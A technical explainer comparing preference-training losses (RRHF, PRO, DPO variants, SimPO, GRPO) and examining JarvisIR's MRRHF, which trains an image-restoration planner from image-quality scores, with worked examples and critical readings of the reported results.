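Chen and colleagues argue that the policy's own ranking of answers matters because the policy generates them without correction from the reference model. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model samples from an enormous number of possible answers, and in the example C has a probability of about one in 1.2 million and A about one in 66 million. Swapping those probabilities would hardly change what a user sees, unless the model also learned something general from the comparison.

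Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia through DPO training and found that ranking accuracy and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at first rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suspect that fitting the preference pairs too hard damages the general writing ability that a model acquires in pretraining.

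That is a possible concern for RRHF, which targets the order of the answers and has no reference model. The finding may not carry over, though, because RRHF's rank loss, unlike DPO's loss, falls to zero once the order is right. The main experiments trained only with DPO, on one text dataset.

RRHF has the advantage that it acts directly and only on pairs in the wrong order and needs no second model during training. DPO also trains on pairs that were in the right order from the start, but it penalises departures from the reference model.

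### Losses for the whole ranking

RRHF breaks a ranking into separate pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, instead compare each answer with all the answers below it. Their method, PRO, uses the same length-normalised log-probability $p$ as RRHF. With $y_1$ the best answer and $y_n$ the worst, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

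For the earlier values of −0.9, −1.1 and −0.7 for A, B and C, the first fraction gives A a 33% share among the three answers. The second fraction leaves out A and gives B a 40% share against C. The probability of the correct ranking is the product of the two, 13%, so the loss is 2.02. If all three answers had the same $p$, each of the six possible rankings would have a probability of 17% and the loss would be 1.79.

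Unlike RRHF's rank loss, PRO's doesn't reach zero when the order is right. If A, B and C had values of −0.7, −0.9 and −1.1, the loss would still be 1.51. PRO therefore strongly pushes the answers further apart. Even with two answers, the better one's typical token would have to be 19 times as probable as the worse one's for its share to reach 95%. Song and colleagues add a cross-entropy loss on the best answer, as in RRHF, and give it more weight for longer rankings: 0.05 for two answers, 0.2 for three and 1.25 for six.

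They also propose a version that uses the sizes of the rewards. It divides each $p$ by a temperature. For a worse answer, the temperature is one divided by the gap between its reward and the reward of the top answer in that comparison. The top answer gets the smallest of those temperatures. With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the first comparison then pushes C down about twice as hard as B, instead of about 1.5 times as hard without the temperatures.

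DPO has a version for whole rankings as well. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward gives

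$$L_{\mathrm{list}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{\hat r_i}}, \qquad \hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

The list version of DPO uses the same fractions as PRO, but each answer's score is its change relative to the reference model. All the scores are zero at the start of training, so the loss for three answers begins at $\log 6$, or about 1.79. As in ordinary DPO, this starting loss doesn't depend on how the model initially ranks the answers. With two answers, the list version reduces to ordinary DPO.

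*LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) shows that these methods correspond to established losses from research on search engines, which also rank items. It criticises most of them for ignoring how far apart the answers' rewards are. Rewards of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second ranking could easily be noise. The criticism is correct for RRHF, list-based DPO and the basic form of PRO, but *LiPO* applies it to PRO as a whole and overlooks the version with temperatures.

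Liu, Qin and colleagues propose weighting each pair in DPO's loss by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{r_i} - 2^{r_j}\big| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\tau_i$ is the answer's current place in the model's own ranking. Suppose the model's scores put C first, A second and B third. The pair A and C then has a weight of 0.36, B and C 0.25, and A and B only 0.06. Most of the effort goes into removing the worst answer from the top. RRHF would give the two pairs involving C equal weight.

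### SimPO

SimPO is closer to RRHF than DPO is, because it drops the reference model and compares averages per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss for a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$ as

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta p_w - \beta p_l - \gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a margin like the one RRHF leaves out. The SimPO paper recommends values of 2 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss for A and C starts at 1.62. If their averages were swapped, so that the two answers started in the right order, it would start at 1.04. So SimPO, unlike DPO, penalises a wrong initial order more than a right one.

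Unlike RRHF's rank loss, SimPO also keeps training the model to widen the gap after A overtakes C. The loss is 1.31 when the two answers score equally and falls to $\log 2$ only when A leads by $\gamma/\beta$, here 0.5 per token. As the lead grows further, the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

SimPO has no cross-entropy term and uses two answers at a time. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, scored them with a separate model and trained on the best and the worst. RRHF could have made ten pairs from the same five answers. SLiC-HF, which they also compared, shares RRHF's cross-entropy term and cut-off, but adds a fixed margin and uses total log-probabilities instead of averages.

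Researchers disagree about using average log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues defend the average as close to the quantity that guides generation, and report that DPO left only about half of its training pairs in the right order by this measure. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. A model normally samples each token from its ordinary probabilities, so a longer answer with a higher average can still be less probable as a whole. The stronger argument for averaging is that a loss on total log-probabilities has to inflate the probabilities of longer preferred answers to rank them first.

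Like RRHF's loss, SimPO's does not limit drift from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from that model stayed low anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. A different dataset or learning rate could therefore produce more drift.

### How GRPO compares a group of answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward model or a rule scores them. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

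$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The group's average replaces PPO's value model as the estimate of what reward to expect. The standard deviation, std, measures how spread out the rewards are. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Training raises the probabilities of tokens in above-average answers and lowers those in below-average ones:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

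Here $G$ is the number of answers, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability at sampling time. The clip function limits that ratio, as in PPO. PPO subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts its own directly into the objective, which keeps the advantages simple to compute. The original experiments sampled 64 answers per question and made one update before sampling again.

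With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, B and C, the advantages are 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28. B's reward is close to the average, so training hardly changes B's probability. If B's reward were 0.79, the advantages would be 0.72, 0.69 and −1.41, and training would favour B almost as strongly as A. RRHF's rank loss is the same in both cases because the ranking doesn't change.

However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards. The two lists from *LiPO*, with gaps of 0.49 and 0.01, both give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO therefore uses the relative spacing of the rewards within a group, but can still magnify tiny differences. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this division.

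GRPO also ignores how the policy currently orders the answers, so it raises A's probability even if A is already the most probable. But it trains on fresh samples, so once C becomes very improbable, the policy rarely generates it and training rarely pushes it down further. RRHF goes through the same list of answers several times and relies on its cut-off to stop pushing C down.

Generating fresh samples also takes time. When Yuan and colleagues tried RRHF with online sampling, training took about 30 hours, compared with 8 to 12 hours for sampling and training in the usual offline version.

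### What multimodal developers use now

GRPO and its successors are now the usual choice for reinforcement learning on multimodal models, especially for reasoning. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), an open training recipe, presents GRPO and two modified versions, DAPO and GSPO, as its algorithms. DAPO addresses instability and a length bias in GRPO, while GSPO calculates the probability ratio for the whole answer instead of for each token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the final training stage for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL covers maths, reading text in images and locating objects. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another successor, which its developers used to train Qwen3-VL models.

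GRPO also works with human feedback. *What to Edit Next* (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that suggests further edits to an image. The reward model learned from users' clicks, and the policy wrote eight sets of suggestions for each conversation. This is close to classic RLHF, except that the group's average reward replaces the value model.

PPO is used less than it was, mainly because it is computationally demanding. *UniRL* (2025) uses GRPO for models that both interpret and generate images, to avoid PPO's value model and DPO's ready-made preference pairs. But *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) still lists PPO beside GRPO as one of two classic algorithms for models that plan and use tools, and *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses both PPO and GRPO as baselines.

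The case for GRPO over PPO is weaker on quality. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the Logic-RL project got clearly better results from PPO, though only on text puzzles. Papers also differ in how they describe each method's place in the field. *MM-Doc-R1* (April 2026) called PPO the earliest and most widely adopted method for language models and GRPO an increasingly popular one. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (July 2026) described GRPO and its variants as "a new mainstream paradigm".

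Offline preference training is still used as a first stage because it takes less compute. *InternVL3.5* (2025) first trained on answers collected in advance, using mixed preference optimization, and then switched to GSPO. The paper reports that offline training is more efficient but usually has a lower performance ceiling, and that combining the stages worked better than either alone while using much less GPU time. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) attributes such a ceiling in DPO to its dependence on the quality and coverage of a fixed dataset. The same is true of RRHF with offline answers.

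Ranking losses like RRHF's are much less prominent. The *Landscape* survey lists REINFORCE (an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm), PPO, GRPO and DPO as the canonical methods, but not RRHF. All this evidence comes from surveys and individual recipes, which can show the direction of the field but not each method's exact share. It suggests that GRPO has largely replaced PPO for multimodal reasoning and reduced DPO to a supporting role, while RRHF never became a standard choice.

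Reinforcement learning has moved closer to RRHF in one respect, though, as some developers now train without a reference model. InternVL3.5 did so in its online stage, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for text models, removed the KL term from GRPO even when a learned reward model supplied the scores. Others keep the KL term. *What to Edit Next* used a KL coefficient of 0.15, almost four times the 0.04 in the original GRPO experiments.

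## How can a model learn from real images that have no correct answer?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy correct answers, so it can't use unpaired images, such as a rainy photograph with no clear version of the same scene. But a scorer can still rank several attempts to repair such an image. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *JarvisIR*, used this idea to train a vision-language model on photographs spoiled by rain, fog, snow or darkness, mainly for use in self-driving cars.

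### A model that plans repairs

Given a photograph, JarvisIR writes a short assessment of the damage, then a plan listing the restoration tools to run, in order. The tools that edit the image are separate neural networks, each built for jobs such as removing haze or noise. A program runs the plan and passes each tool's output to the next.

The order matters because each tool works on the previous tool's output. Sharpening a noisy image, for instance, sharpens the noise too. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. The tool list in the supplement to *JarvisIR* has three networks for removing rain, two for haze, three for darkness and two for blur. A photograph with all four problems allows 24 orders and 36 combinations of networks, or 864 plans.

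The main alternative is an all-in-one network that repairs many kinds of damage. Lin and colleagues argue that such networks perform poorly on photographs taken in real weather because they learned from synthetic images, and because real photographs often have several kinds of damage at once.

JarvisIR's base model is Llava-Llama3-8B, which connects an image encoder to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and fine-tuned the whole language model, first with SFT on synthetic images and then with MRRHF, their extension of RRHF, on real ones.

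### Why synthetic weather is not enough

For the SFT stage, Lin and colleagues deliberately degraded clean daytime photographs. Their fog simulator estimates the distance to each part of the scene and fades the distant parts more. The night simulator darkens the raw sensor data and adds camera noise and lens flare. A physics-based renderer adds raindrops and streaks, and an image generator adds snow.

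A damaged image made this way comes with its clean original, so researchers can measure how close each repair gets to it and find a correct plan by trial. *RestoreAgent* (2024), an earlier planning system trained on synthetic damage, ranked plans by how closely their results matched the original. Lin and colleagues adopted its exhaustive search, which tries different orders and tools on each image and keeps the best plan.

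Another vision-language model wrote the assessments by comparing the damaged image with the clean one. GPT-4V then produced 20 versions of each instruction and answer, and people selected five. This gave 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. At five pairs per image, that implies about 30,000 different images, although the supplement describes the 150,000 as pairs of images.

SFT on this data teaches the model which plan suits each kind of simulated damage. Real damage looks different because a single photograph, such as one taken through a wet windscreen, may combine drops, streaks, blur and noise in a way that no simulator produced. Lin and colleagues say the SFT model hallucinates more and chooses worse plans on such images. However, they tested JarvisIR only on real photographs, so it's unclear how much worse the model does on them than on synthetic images.

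Adding real photographs to the SFT data would not solve the problem by itself, because someone would still have to supply a good plan for each photograph with no clean original to check it against.

### One rainy photograph in MRRHF

Lin and colleagues collected 80,000 real photographs from the internet and public datasets, covering night, rain, fog and snow. They held out 500 of each condition for testing, 2,000 in total, and used the remaining 78,000 or so for MRRHF.

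The supplement to *JarvisIR* includes a rainy photograph for which the SFT model chose a poor plan: brighten the image, remove haze, then remove raindrops. The result still had raindrops on it and a blurred background. MRRHF trains on a photograph like this in five steps:

1. The fixed SFT model writes several different answers, using the same diverse beam search as the original RRHF experiments. Each answer contains an assessment and a plan.
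2. The model in training, which started as a copy of the SFT model, writes further answers. These widen the search, while the fixed model's answers keep some reasonable plans on the list.
3. A program runs each plan and produces one restored image per answer.
4. Three image-quality models (Q-Instruct, MUSIQ and MANIQA) score each restored image, and the sum of their standardised scores becomes the answer's reward.
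5. The model in training calculates its length-normalised log-probability for each answer, and the loss compares these values with the rewards.

The overall loss has three parts:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{rank}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{ft}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{er}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{rank}}$ is RRHF's rank loss with each pair weighted by the gap between its two rewards. $L_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the cross-entropy on the answer with the highest reward, as in RRHF. $L_{\mathrm{er}}$ is an entropy term meant to stop the model from putting all its probability on a few answers. The printed formula has the wrong sign for this, because adding entropy to a loss that training minimises would make the answers less varied. Presumably the code subtracts it.

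Suppose the list for the rainy photograph contains three plans. Plan A is the SFT model's original choice. Plan B removes noise, then raindrops, then blur, and plan C removes only raindrops. The scorers put B first, C second and A last, but the model in training gives A, B and C log-probabilities of −0.30, −0.42 and −0.50 per token. A is more probable than both better plans, so the rank loss lowers A's probability and raises those of B and C. B and C are already in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the rank loss. The cross-entropy raises B's probability further.

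The three-plan list is invented, but JarvisIR did choose plan B for this photograph after MRRHF. Plans A and B use the same network to remove the raindrops, so the better result must come from the other steps. Lin and colleagues picked this single example to show their method at its best.

MRRHF rewards only the plan, although the answer also contains the assessment. Two answers with the same plan produce the same image, apart from any randomness in the tools, even if one describes damage that isn't there. But the log-probability is averaged over all the tokens, so the words of the assessment count as much as the names of the tools. The reward doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, so the claim that MRRHF reduces hallucinations rests on better plans. The assessments also seem to matter little for the result, since the average MUSIQ score was 71.17 when the model wrote only the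 plan and 71.43 when it wrote both.

Running the tools accounts for most of the extra work compared with text-only RRHF. With five different plans per photograph, one pass through the data would take 390,000 restorations, each using one or more networks. Developers can run the fixed model's plans once and reuse the scores, but they have to run new plans as training goes on. Lin and colleagues chose lightweight tools rather than the best available. They trained for three passes on eight A100 GPUs.

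### The feedback does not come from people

Lin and colleagues call this stage "human feedback alignment", but all the feedback comes from the three scorers, and no person ranks the plans or the restored images. People influence the feedback only indirectly, because developers fitted some of these scorers to human ratings of other photographs.

Lin and colleagues also call the training unsupervised, which is accurate in that nobody labelled the real photographs. But the model still depends on the supervised first stage, and the scorers set its standard for a good photograph. Where their scores differ from human taste, MRRHF trains the model to follow the scores.

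### Are the plans better?

Lin and colleagues tested each plan by ranking it against all the possible plans for the same photograph. The ranking score is the sum of four standardised image-quality measures. A position of 10% means a plan is at the edge of the top tenth.

| How the plan was chosen | Score | Position among all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Random order and tools | 1.12 | 43.2% |
| Random order, tools from JarvisIR | 2.66 | 34.7% |
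| Order from JarvisIR, random tools | 3.08 | 23.4% |
| Human expert, one plan per type of scene | 3.94 | 22.5% |
| Human expert, one plan per photograph | 4.85 | 18.6% |
| JarvisIR after SFT | 5.17 | 14.3% |
| JarvisIR after MRRHF | 6.21 | 4.8% |

MRRHF moved the average plan from the top 14.3% to the top 4.8%. In the table, plans that used only JarvisIR's order ranked higher than plans that used only its tools, which suggests that a good order matters more than a good choice of tools. Random plans do better than 50% because Lin and colleagues gave them the correct list of problems to fix.

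The SFT model was already ahead of the human expert, so the synthetic training had transferred considerably to real photographs. MRRHF therefore improved a model that was working fairly well.

The comparison with the expert is less impressive than it looks because image-quality models judged the results. An expert who preferred a natural-looking photograph to a high-scoring one would lose points. The expert's rank was not unusually low, though. In the synthetic tests of *RestoreAgent*, which compared results with clean originals, the human expert's plans ranked between 20.5% and 25.1%, depending on the measure.

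These positions also imply that somebody scored the full set of plans for each test photograph. The same search on the training photographs would have found the top-scoring plan for each one, and SFT could then have trained the model to copy it. That plan would not necessarily be correct, but MRRHF has nothing more reliable to learn from. MRRHF's practical advantage is that it only has to run the few plans to which the model assigns a high probability, instead of hundreds.

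### What the 50% improvement measures

Lin and colleagues report a 50% improvement over "existing methods" in the average of all perception metrics. These metrics are the scorers' ratings of how good the restored images look, so higher scores don't by themselves mean that a car's software would recognise more pedestrians.

The table gives scores averaged over the four kinds of scene, and higher is better in every column. DA-CLIP and AutoDIR are two of the stronger all-in-one networks in the comparison. The figures for original RRHF and MRRHF come from the supplement to *JarvisIR*.

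| System | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA+ | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-CLIP | 60.4 | 0.354 | 0.587 | 2.81 |
| AutoDIR | 60.9 | 0.354 | 0.583 | 2.87 |
| JarvisIR, SFT only | 66.6 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 3.82 |
| JarvisIR, SFT and original RRHF | 63.9 | 0.509 | 0.539 | 3.59 |
| JarvisIR, SFT and MRRHF | 71.4 | 0.710 | 0.730 | 4.41 |

The 50% figure is consistent with a comparison with the all-in-one networks, since the relative gains on the four measures average 50% over DA-CLIP and 49% over AutoDIR. Half of that average comes from the MANIQA score, which doubled, while the MUSIQ score rose by less than a fifth.

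So the headline figure compares the complete system, with its specialised tools, against single networks. By the same calculation, JarvisIR was already 28% better than DA-CLIP after SFT. MRRHF then improved the SFT model by about 16%, which is the figure relevant to learning from rankings. Two of the measures, MUSIQ and MANIQA, also supplied rewards during training, but the other two improved by about 15% each, so the gains aren't confined to the scores that the model trained on.

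Oddly, all four averages for original RRHF are below those of the SFT model, so a second stage of training with plain RRHF made the results worse. Lin and colleagues describe this as "limited improvement" and blame RRHF's fixed set of answers, on which a model can over-optimise. That could cause a decline, but the RRHF experiments on text showed clear gains with fixed answers. An untuned setting or a difference between the two evaluations could also be the cause. Until somebody repeats the comparison, MRRHF's advantage over SFT is better supported than its much larger advantage over RRHF.

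### When a high score hides a wrong picture

MUSIQ and the other scorers rate the restored image without comparing it to the damaged one, so they can detect noise or blur but not whether a road sign has changed. *HarnessIR* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows restored images that score well above the true clean photograph even though the restoration has altered much of the scene.

In one of their tests, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 directly restored 200 real photographs that had no clean versions, and it had the best result on all five no-reference measures. But an independent vision-language model, which compared each result with the damaged photograph, gave it 16.9 out of 100 for preserving the content, the lowest mark in the comparison. In other examples, image generators turned night into day and removed snow from the scene. One also made the trees appear to have leaves.

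According to Kong and colleagues, such cases are rare with older restoration networks but common with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. JarvisIR uses both types. Its tools for brightening night scenes include a network that translates night into day, and its improved plan for the rainy photograph ended with a diffusion model. Kong and colleagues did not test JarvisIR, so it is unclear how often it alters content.

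*Restore-R1* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a related system, removes the supervised stage as well. Its agent is an image encoder with a small network that picks the next tool, with 0.28 billion parameters in all. The agent learned by reinforcement learning similar to PPO, without clean images or correct plans. Its only reward came from DeQA-Score, an image-quality model.

Lu and colleagues tested the agent on images with synthetic damage, so they could also compare the results with clean originals. In all four test settings, it beat AgenticIR, an agent that uses GPT-4 for planning, on every measure that doesn't use the original, but did worse on PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures how closely the pixels match the original. In the first setting, its PSNR was 19.5 decibels against AgenticIR's 20.9, or about 38% more squared error. The agent had learned to produce images that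 score better on quality measures but are further from the originals. Tests on real photographs alone, like those of JarvisIR, cannot reveal this pattern because they have no clean originals for comparison.

### HP-Edit: a scorer built from a few hundred ratings

*HP-Edit* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the lack of people and the problem of a scorer that sees only the result. In its task, image editing, a user supplies a photograph and an instruction, such as "Remove all apples in the image", and a generator produces the edited version. This task also has no single correct answer, since many different pictures without apples would satisfy the instruction.

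Li and colleagues collected about 50 to 100 examples for each of eight kinds of edit, and people rated them from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means the edit doesn't follow the instruction, 3 means it generally follows it but doesn't look good, and 5 means it does everything asked and looks realistic.

The scorer is an existing vision-language model. Li and colleagues refined its prompt rather than training it on these ratings. They started with the rating scale and added questions for each kind of edit, such as whether the original object had been completely replaced, until the model's scores closely matched the human ones. The model receives the original photograph, the edited one and the instruction, so it can penalise unwanted changes to the scene, which JarvisIR's scorers can't do.

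The scorer then took over from the people. Li and colleagues gathered real photographs, had a vision-language model write the instructions, and edited each photograph with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. The final dataset has 55,795 cases. They trained the editor with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2s + 5}}$$

where $s$ is the score from 0 to 5. A score of 2 gives a reward of 0.27, a 3 gives 0.73, a 4 gives 0.95 and a 5 gives 0.99. The formula draws the sharpest line between edits that mostly fail and edits that mostly succeed. Because of GRPO's standardisation, though, a group made up only of 4s and 5s can still produce a strong training signal.

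Five people rated the edits on the same scale, and their average rating rose from 4.34 before training to 4.55 after. The scorer's average rose by almost the same amount, from 4.47 to 4.67, and its scores on separate examples had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. The gain is modest, partly because the original editor was already close to the maximum score. The human ratings are better evidence that the edits improved than higher scores from models alone.

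The results on an outside benchmark are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that HP-Edit raised the overall score on the English version from 7.54 to 8.30. On the Chinese version, where the original editor scored 8.12, they list the same three scores for HP-Edit as on the English one, so one set may be a copying error.

HP-Edit uses reinforcement learning instead of a rank loss and trains the image generator instead of a planner, but its scorer doesn't depend on either choice. Step 4 of MRRHF could use a few hundred human ratings of restored photographs and a scorer that also takes the damaged original as input, without any change to the loss.

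### Candidates have to differ

MRRHF needs a scorer that works without a correct answer, and candidates of different quality. If every answer to a photograph contains the same plan, the rewards are nearly equal and the ranking carries no useful information. The cross-entropy loss still trains the model to copy one of the answers, so the model becomes more confident in a plan it already preferred.

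This happens easily with planning models. In *TIR-Agent*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight plans per image from a restoration agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B. More than 35% of the plans were identical. Among the plans that differed, only about 10% had the same tasks in a different order, and even fewer used different tools for the same tasks.

Jia and colleagues blamed the SFT stage, which had taught the model a narrow set of habits. They added copies of the SFT examples with the tasks in random order and sometimes with one tool swapped for another. Many of these altered examples must contain worse plans than the originals, but they give the model a wider range of plans to compare later. MRRHF addresses the same problem later, by searching for diverse answers and adding the entropy term.

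The photographs can also be too easy. Many edits in HP-Edit's dataset had received the top score of 5 before filtering. When Li and colleagues trained on the unfiltered set with a basic version of the scorer's prompt, the editor's average score fell from 4.47 to 4.39. It rose to 4.58 when they kept the same prompt but removed the edits that had scored 5. Refining the prompt added another 0.09, so choosing harder examples helped more than improving the scorer in this experiment.

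Finally, as with text, at least some of the candidates have to be good. The supervised stage on synthetic images is therefore worth keeping, even though it transfers imperfectly to real images, because it helps the model produce good plans to rank.

### Restoration agents after JarvisIR

The developers of JarvisIR switched to another algorithm within months. *JarvisArt* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) presents an agent that retouches photographs with more than 200 Adobe Lightroom tools. After SFT on 50,000 examples, the developers trained the agent with a version of GRPO that compares four answers per request.

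The rewards are different too. One compares the chosen tools and settings with a known correct edit, and another compares the finished image with a target image. The developers created these edits and targets by applying Lightroom presets to photographs and having people pick the best results. JarvisArt therefore doesn't learn from unpaired images, and its results don't show whether GRPO would have worked better than MRRHF on JarvisIR's task.

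Its ablation does support starting with SFT. The average pixel error was 14.4 after SFT alone, 17.6 after reinforcement learning alone and 12.4 after both. The comparison is not quite even, because reinforcement learning alone used only 5,000 examples, a tenth as many.

Other restoration agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues trained TIR-Agent with group-based rewards, as in GRPO, but used synthetic images so that the reward could include similarity to the clean original. On a common synthetic benchmark with three groups of images, they report higher PSNR than earlier agents in two groups and slightly lower PSNR than the best one in the third. TIR-Agent also had the highest MUSIQ score in all three. Including the original in the reward thus seems to avoid the trade-off seen in Restore-R1, but it requires training on simulated damage again. In *PaAgent*,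 Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined image-quality scores with a judgement of whether the model had identified the damage correctly, a part of the answer that MRRHF's reward ignores.

The planner may not need fine-tuning. HarnessIR, one of the newest systems, leaves every model unchanged. A vision-language model examines the photograph and writes detailed instructions for a general image editor, including what the editor must not alter. It then checks the result and, if necessary, starts again from the damaged photograph. Kong and colleagues tested this on 200 real photographs that have clean versions. The damaged photographs had an average PSNR of 25.3. AgenticIR and 4KAgent, two earlier agents that chain specialised tools, reduced it to 22.4 and 22.2, so their output was further from the clean versions than the untouched input was. HarnessIR with Google's Nano Banana 2 raised it to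 26.6.

Kong and colleagues argue that no plan can be better than the tools it uses, and that tools built for one kind of damage work poorly when several kinds interact. This also applies to JarvisIR, since MRRHF can only teach it to use the same tools better. It is unknown whether JarvisIR's results would also have been worse than the untouched photographs.

*SIR-Agent* (2026) includes JarvisIR in a comparison on kinds of damage that were new to the agents. In the published examples, JarvisIR left smoke over a path and plants, and strengthened the green cast on an underwater photograph. A competitor chose these examples, and the supplement to *JarvisIR* lists underwater images among the tasks it cannot handle. JarvisIR's developers expect that new data and tools would let it adapt quickly, but that would require another round of training, whereas SIR-Agent adapts by revising its written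 skills, without fine-tuning.

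## What happens when several rewards are combined into one ranking?

MRRHF's rank loss takes one reward per answer, but three image-quality models score each restored photograph on different scales. On JarvisIR's test photographs, average MUSIQ scores lie between 60 and 75, while average MANIQA scores stay below 1. MRRHF raised the MUSIQ average by 4.8 points and the MANIQA average by 0.15. If the two scores were simply added, MUSIQ would account for 97% of the combined gain, although MANIQA improved more in relative terms.

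Following *RestoreAgent*, Lin and colleagues standardise the scores before adding them:

$$r = \sum_{m} \frac{s_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the score from image-quality model $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores. A standardised score of +1.5 means the image scored 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean.

### A gain on one score can hide a loss on another

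Suppose two scorers rate two plans for the same photograph. Plan X gets +1.5 and −0.5, and plan Y gets +0.4 from both. X's total is 1.0 and Y's is 0.8, so X ranks first even though the second scorer rates its result below average. If X smears textures and only the second scorer detects this, MRRHF will still train the model to prefer X.

Standardising also gives every scorer the same influence, however reliable it is, and two that score answers similarly can together outweigh a third. JarvisIR uses two conventional image-quality networks, MUSIQ and MANIQA, and one vision-language model, Q-Instruct.

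### Which images set the average?

Lin and colleagues' formula leaves open which images go into the mean and standard deviation. They could be the candidate restorations of one photograph or a much larger collection. The mean has no effect on the ranking, because it cancels in the difference between two plans for the same photograph:

$$r_X - r_Y = \sum_{m} \frac{s_{X,m} - s_{Y,m}}{\sigma_m}$$

The standard deviation matters because it sets how much weight each scorer gets. Suppose X beats Y by 3 points on MUSIQ but loses by 0.02 on MANIQA. If the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, measured across a large collection, X wins by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If they are 3 and 0.01, measured across the candidates for this one photograph, Y wins by 2 − 1 = 1.

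Standardising rewards within one photograph's list would make the list's average exactly zero, but the training averages that Lin and colleagues report in their supplement include 0.67, 0.40 and −0.87. They either standardised over a larger collection or calculated these averages in some other way.

The supplement also gives the range of rewards as −1 to 1, without explanation, but the formula doesn't limit them to that range. The sum of three independent standardised scores has a standard deviation of 1.7, and if the sums follow a bell curve, more than half fall outside the range. Lin and colleagues may have rescaled or clipped the rewards in a step the formula omits, or the range may refer only to averages.

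Standardising a large collection of scores can make one unusual score extreme. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, give the example of a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, where standardising turns the 0 into about −16. They found that such values destabilised reinforcement learning, so they ignored any that were more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a list of only six candidates, a standardised score can't go beyond about 2.2 in either direction.

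### Weighting pairs by the reward gap

The scale of the rewards affects training because MRRHF uses their size as well as their order. In an idea adapted from PRO, it multiplies each pair's loss by the gap between the two rewards:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} (r_j - r_i)\,\max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

For the earlier answers A, B and C, with rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the costs become:

| Better answer | Worse answer | Reward gap | Cost in RRHF | Cost in MRRHF |
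|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B | C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The total falls from 0.6 to 0.30. RRHF raises A and B with equal weight, whereas MRRHF raises A with a weight of 0.7 and B with a weight of 0.4, and lowers C with a weight of 1.1. The loss still reaches zero as soon as the order is right, so the weights don't require wider gaps between the answers' probabilities.

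Lin and colleagues argue that an answer almost as good as the best one is neutral rather than bad, and that punishing it heavily confuses the model. They describe the original RRHF as applying the same penalty to every answer below the best. That is a simplification, because RRHF compares all pairs. With six answers, up to five pairs can push the worst one down, but only one can push down the second-best. Their criticism is still correct within a single pair.

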